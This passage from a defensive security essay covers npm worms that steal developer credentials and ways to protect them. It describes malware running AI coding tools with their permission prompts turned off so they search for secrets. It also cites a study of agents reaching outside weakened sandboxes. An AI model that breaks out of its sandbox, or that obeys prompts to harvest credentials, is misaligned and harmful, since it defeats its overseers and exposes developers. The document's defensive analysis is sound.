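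| Credential proxy under a separate account | Hides the token, but forwards any request its rules allow | Hides the token, but the script may be able to send requests | No help: the attacker can read the proxy's memory | Little help unless encryption protects the stored token |
| Approval on a phone, enforced by npm | Helps if the developer notices the malicious change | Helps for the same reason: the script cannot approve its own request | Helps if the phone gets the details from npm and not from the laptop | Helps unless the thief also has the unlocked phone |

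A remote attacker without any of these footholds can do little unless they have a copied bearer token, which works from anywhere. Most of the methods limit what an attacker can take from the host, but few limit what the attacker can do while on it.

### The s1ngularity attack

On 26 August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a JavaScript build system with around six million weekly installs. According to Choda, they had stolen Nx's npm publishing token by exploiting an automated workflow in its GitHub repository. An install script in the malicious versions searched developers' machines for credentials and uploaded them to public repositories in the victims' GitHub accounts.

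GitGuardian (2025) had copies of these uploads, though GitHub soon deleted most of them. It found 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 repositories and counted each repository as one compromised machine. That machine count is probably close, but Wiz's *s1ngularity* describes numbered repository names, so some victims may have had more than one repository. About half of the secrets still worked when GitGuardian checked them.

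The script also ran any AI command-line tools it found, such as Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, with their permission prompts turned off, and prompted them to search for sensitive files. This let the attackers use the tools' logins without copying them. The AI company would have received an ordinary request from the developer's own installation.

GitGuardian found that only 95 of 366 targeted systems, or 26%, produced the list of files that the prompt requested. It suggests that many of the tools refused, and some replied that the request looked like credential theft. Some may have failed for different reasons, such as not being logged in. Wiz observed the technique succeed in hundreds of cases, so the two companies probably examined different sets of victims. A refusal gave limited protection because the script also searched for credentials itself.

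On 28 August the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public. GitGuardian found 82,901 secrets in 2,399 of them, including 11,168 that still worked, about ten times as many as in the first haul.

One-hour tokens would have expired before most of this second phase, and tokens tied to hardware keys would not have worked from the attackers' own computers. But the script could have made the repositories public while it was still running on the victims' machines. Shorter token lifetimes would have forced the attackers to act sooner, and they had already automated the first phase.

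### The Shai-Hulud worms

Shai-Hulud is a family of worms (malware that spreads by itself) that use npm packages to reach other package maintainers' machines. The first wave appeared in mid-September 2025, according to DefendEdge's *Major Web Attacks*. *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2025) reports that a second wave on 24 November compromised 425 packages with a combined 132 million monthly downloads. Elastic, a security company, learned that one of its automated build systems had executed the worm and published data to GitHub.

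According to DefendEdge, a scanner flagged up to 400,000 potential secrets in the second wave, of which about 2.5%, or around 10,000, proved authentic. Reports that the wave exposed 400,000 secrets therefore overstate the theft.

In May 2026 the group behind the worms published their source code. GitHub's copy did not stay up for long, but it-daily reports that researchers believe many others still circulate. A new version called CHAINDROP appeared on 4 August, after attackers compromised the maintainer of keyv, a widely used storage library. Elastic's *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) describes how it spreads:

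1. A developer installs an infected package, and its install script runs the worm.
2. The worm searches for credentials with more than 300 patterns, including ones for Claude, Codex, Cursor and other AI tools. It encrypts what it finds and sends it to the attackers.
3. If it finds an npm token, it checks whether the token can publish packages without two-factor authentication.
4. If so, it lists every package the victim may publish and downloads the latest release of each.
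5. It adds its own files and an install script, raises the version number slightly and publishes the result. Anyone who installs the new version may run the worm in turn.

Elastic counted more than 400 infected packages at the time of writing, and Microsoft reported a similar number across unrelated publishers. The security company Aikido counted at least 868 packages in 1,381 versions. TechRadar's headline, *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, is probably based on the version count.

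CHAINDROP copies the token, but it could spread without doing so because the worm can publish immediately from the victim's machine. A token with five minutes left would be enough, and tying the token to that machine would not by itself prevent the attack. Ganesan expects the Agent Authenticator to block Shai-Hulud because releases need human approval and credentials don't work from other machines. Against CHAINDROP, most of the protection would have to come from the approval. CHAINDROP's third step supports this, since the worm does not try to publish with tokens that require a second factor.

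The worm also adds settings to a project that run it again when someone starts Claude Code or opens the folder in VS Code. If it has stolen a suitable GitHub token, it adds these settings to up to 50 branches of each repository it can reach. npm 12 blocks the worm's install script by default, but it does not stop these settings from running the worm.

### A separate account for the agent

The easiest remedy is to run the agent's subprocesses under a separate user account. The broker can then recognize the install script by the user it runs as, and if file permissions are set sensibly, the script can't read the developer's SSH key. The runtime needs to run under a different account, or the script may be able to interfere with it.

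The two accounts still have to share the project's files. If the script adds a malicious setting to those files, the setting may run code with the developer's privileges when the developer opens the project in VS Code. The same can happen when the developer runs the project's tests. A developer who uses this arrangement should therefore treat files from the agent's account as untrusted and run them in that account.

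### Why the broker cannot outlast its kernel

All accounts on a machine depend on the same kernel. If the install script exploits a flaw in the kernel, it can defeat the broker at several points:

1. The broker asks which process is calling. The compromised kernel gives the process number of the genuine tool service.
2. The broker checks the program's code signature. The kernel supplies the original file for the check, although the running program is different.
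3. The broker compares the request with its rules. The attacker can change the rules, or the result, in the broker's memory.
4. The broker sends the TPM a hash to sign. The attacker can replace the hash on the way, and the TPM will sign the replacement.

More checks in the broker would not solve this, because the broker needs the kernel to run them. Encrypting its memory in software would not help either, because the broker must keep the decryption key somewhere the kernel can reach.

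A barrier against a compromised kernel must depend on something the kernel does not control, such as a hypervisor, a separate processor or another machine. Windows uses its hypervisor to keep some login secrets from the main kernel. An attacker in that kernel can still ask the isolated software to use a secret, so it also needs a reliable way to decide which requests to accept.

### A virtual machine for each agent

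A virtual machine gives the agent its own kernel. Even if the install script gains administrator rights there, it would need a flaw in the hypervisor, or in a connection between the virtual machine and the host, to reach the broker on the host. If each agent has its own virtual machine, the broker can also tell which agent's machine sent a request, but not whether the request came from the install script.

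The user can delete the virtual machine after each task, along with any malware inside it. Deleting it doesn't undo a release or remove a malicious commit, and doesn't protect against an administrator of the host, who controls the hypervisor.

Shared folders and forwarded sockets can undo much of the separation. If the developer shares the home directory with the virtual machine, the script can read the same tokens as before. Forwarding ssh-agent's socket lets the script request signatures again.

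Agents sometimes go beyond the access they were given. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) found that in deliberately weakened sandboxes, recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they misbehaved there far less often than earlier models. Developers can reduce such behaviour partly by telling the model what it may do. O'Rahilly and Kaviani tested measures that included describing the sandbox's rules and giving the model a way to report weaknesses, and these reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96%. The measures would have no effect on an install script, which runs independently of the model.

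### Signing on another machine

Moving the broker to a company server keeps its memory and keys away from the laptop's administrator. The laptop still has to authenticate to the server, and an attacker who controls the laptop can use whatever it authenticates with. But the server's rules and logs stay outside the attacker's control. The server could allow releases of only one package, limit them to one a day and stop serving the laptop as soon as someone reports a problem.

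The server is more useful if it builds the release itself, as with npm's trusted publishing, because an attacker then has to change the source code first, and a reviewer may notice the change. That review matters because the CHAINDROP worm can also commit changes with stolen GitHub tokens.

### Approval on a second device

A phone can show the developer a request even when an attacker controls the laptop's screen. For this to work, the phone must not depend on the laptop for the description. A safe procedure for an npm release might look like this:

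1. The laptop uploads the release to npm, which holds it without publishing it.
2. npm compares the files with those in the previous release and sends a summary to the phone.
3. The developer reads the summary and approves. The phone signs a hash of the exact files.
4. npm checks the signature and publishes those files only.

CHAINDROP raises the version number slightly, as an ordinary bug fix would, so the summary has to describe more than the package name and version. Showing "adds a script that runs during installation" in the prompt would give the developer a reason to stop. A raw hash would identify the files exactly but mean nothing to most people.

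The attacker can also wait until the developer expects a release and alter the files just before the upload. The developer then sees a real request at the expected time and has to notice one unexpected line in it.

### Approval fatigue

People who receive many prompts may stop reading them. Ganesan acknowledges this risk and limits approvals to actions the mandate lists, but says user studies are needed to establish whether people review the prompts carefully.

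Some evidence comes from related systems. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of its permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably legitimate, so a harmful one would arrive among many routine ones, and the high approval rate does not prove that users were careless. In 2022 an attacker with an Uber contractor's password sent repeated login requests until the contractor accepted one.

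Better design can make people more likely to heed a warning. In a 2013 field study of browser warnings, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt found that Chrome users clicked through 70% of warnings about faulty encryption certificates, while Firefox users clicked through 33%. The browsers also had different users and different rules for repeated warnings, so wording and layout don't explain the whole gap. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that people ignore every warning.

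Repeated attempts favour the attacker. If a developer rejects each malicious request with probability *p*, and the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* requests succeeds is

1 − *p*ᵏ

With *p* = 0.9, a single request succeeds 10% of the time, but the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 65%. A service should therefore treat a rejection as a possible sign of compromise and block further requests until someone investigates. It should also save prompts for actions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as publishing a release or enrolling a device, because asking about every file the agent reads would mostly train the developer to press "Allow".

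### Revoking, rebuilding and enrolling again

Deleting a leaked file does not revoke the credentials in it. GitGuardian notes that many secrets leaked in s1ngularity remained valid after GitHub had removed the public copies. Over 60% of the npm tokens stolen in Shai-Hulud's November wave still worked in early December, according to Xcitium's *Shai-Hulud NPM Malware Attack Exposes 400,000 Secrets and Underscores Supply Chain Risks* (2025), which cites Wiz.

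CHAINDROP's developers also tried to discourage revocation. The worm put a stolen GitHub token in a commit message alongside a warning that blocking it would crash customers' live servers. Elastic calls this intimidation and recommends revoking the tokens.

For the laptop, a sensible order would be:

1. **Disconnect it.** Otherwise, malware may steal the replacement credentials as soon as they arrive. The developer should do the next steps from a different, clean machine.
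2. **Revoke credentials.** This includes npm and GitHub tokens, SSH keys, cloud credentials, browser sessions and the logins of AI tools. Tokens that can publish without two-factor authentication should come first.
3. **Remove what the attacker enrolled.** Changing a password or token may leave a new device, passkey or SSH key in place, as with OpenClaw's paired devices. The developer should review everything added since the earliest possible date of the compromise.
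4. **Clean the repositories and packages.** Elastic advises checking for unauthorized commits with the message "chore: update config" from an address that names Claude. Malicious settings may remain on branches that nobody has opened for months. The developer also needs to withdraw any malicious releases and warn people who installed them.
5. **Rebuild the laptop.** TechRadar advises treating an affected system as compromised even after removing the malware. The developer should erase the disk, reinstall the operating system from a trusted source and restore documents without restoring old programs or startup files. Nx's malware had reportedly added shutdown commands to shell startup files, so copying these from a backup could bring the problem back. If the attacker had administrator rights, the firmware also needs checking or replacing.
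6. **Enrol it again with new keys.** A login session from before the compromise should not be enough to approve this, because the attacker may have a copy. An administrator could check the laptop in person or compare its TPM with the purchase record.

The TPM key needs replacing even if nobody could have copied it, because the attacker may have used it to authorize another key. Nobody can tell from the service's logs which signatures were the attacker's and which were the broker's. Clearing the TPM normally makes the old key files unusable, because it replaces the secret that the TPM uses to derive the keys that encrypt them. The manufacturer's endorsement key survives, so the company can still recognize the chip when the laptop enrols again.
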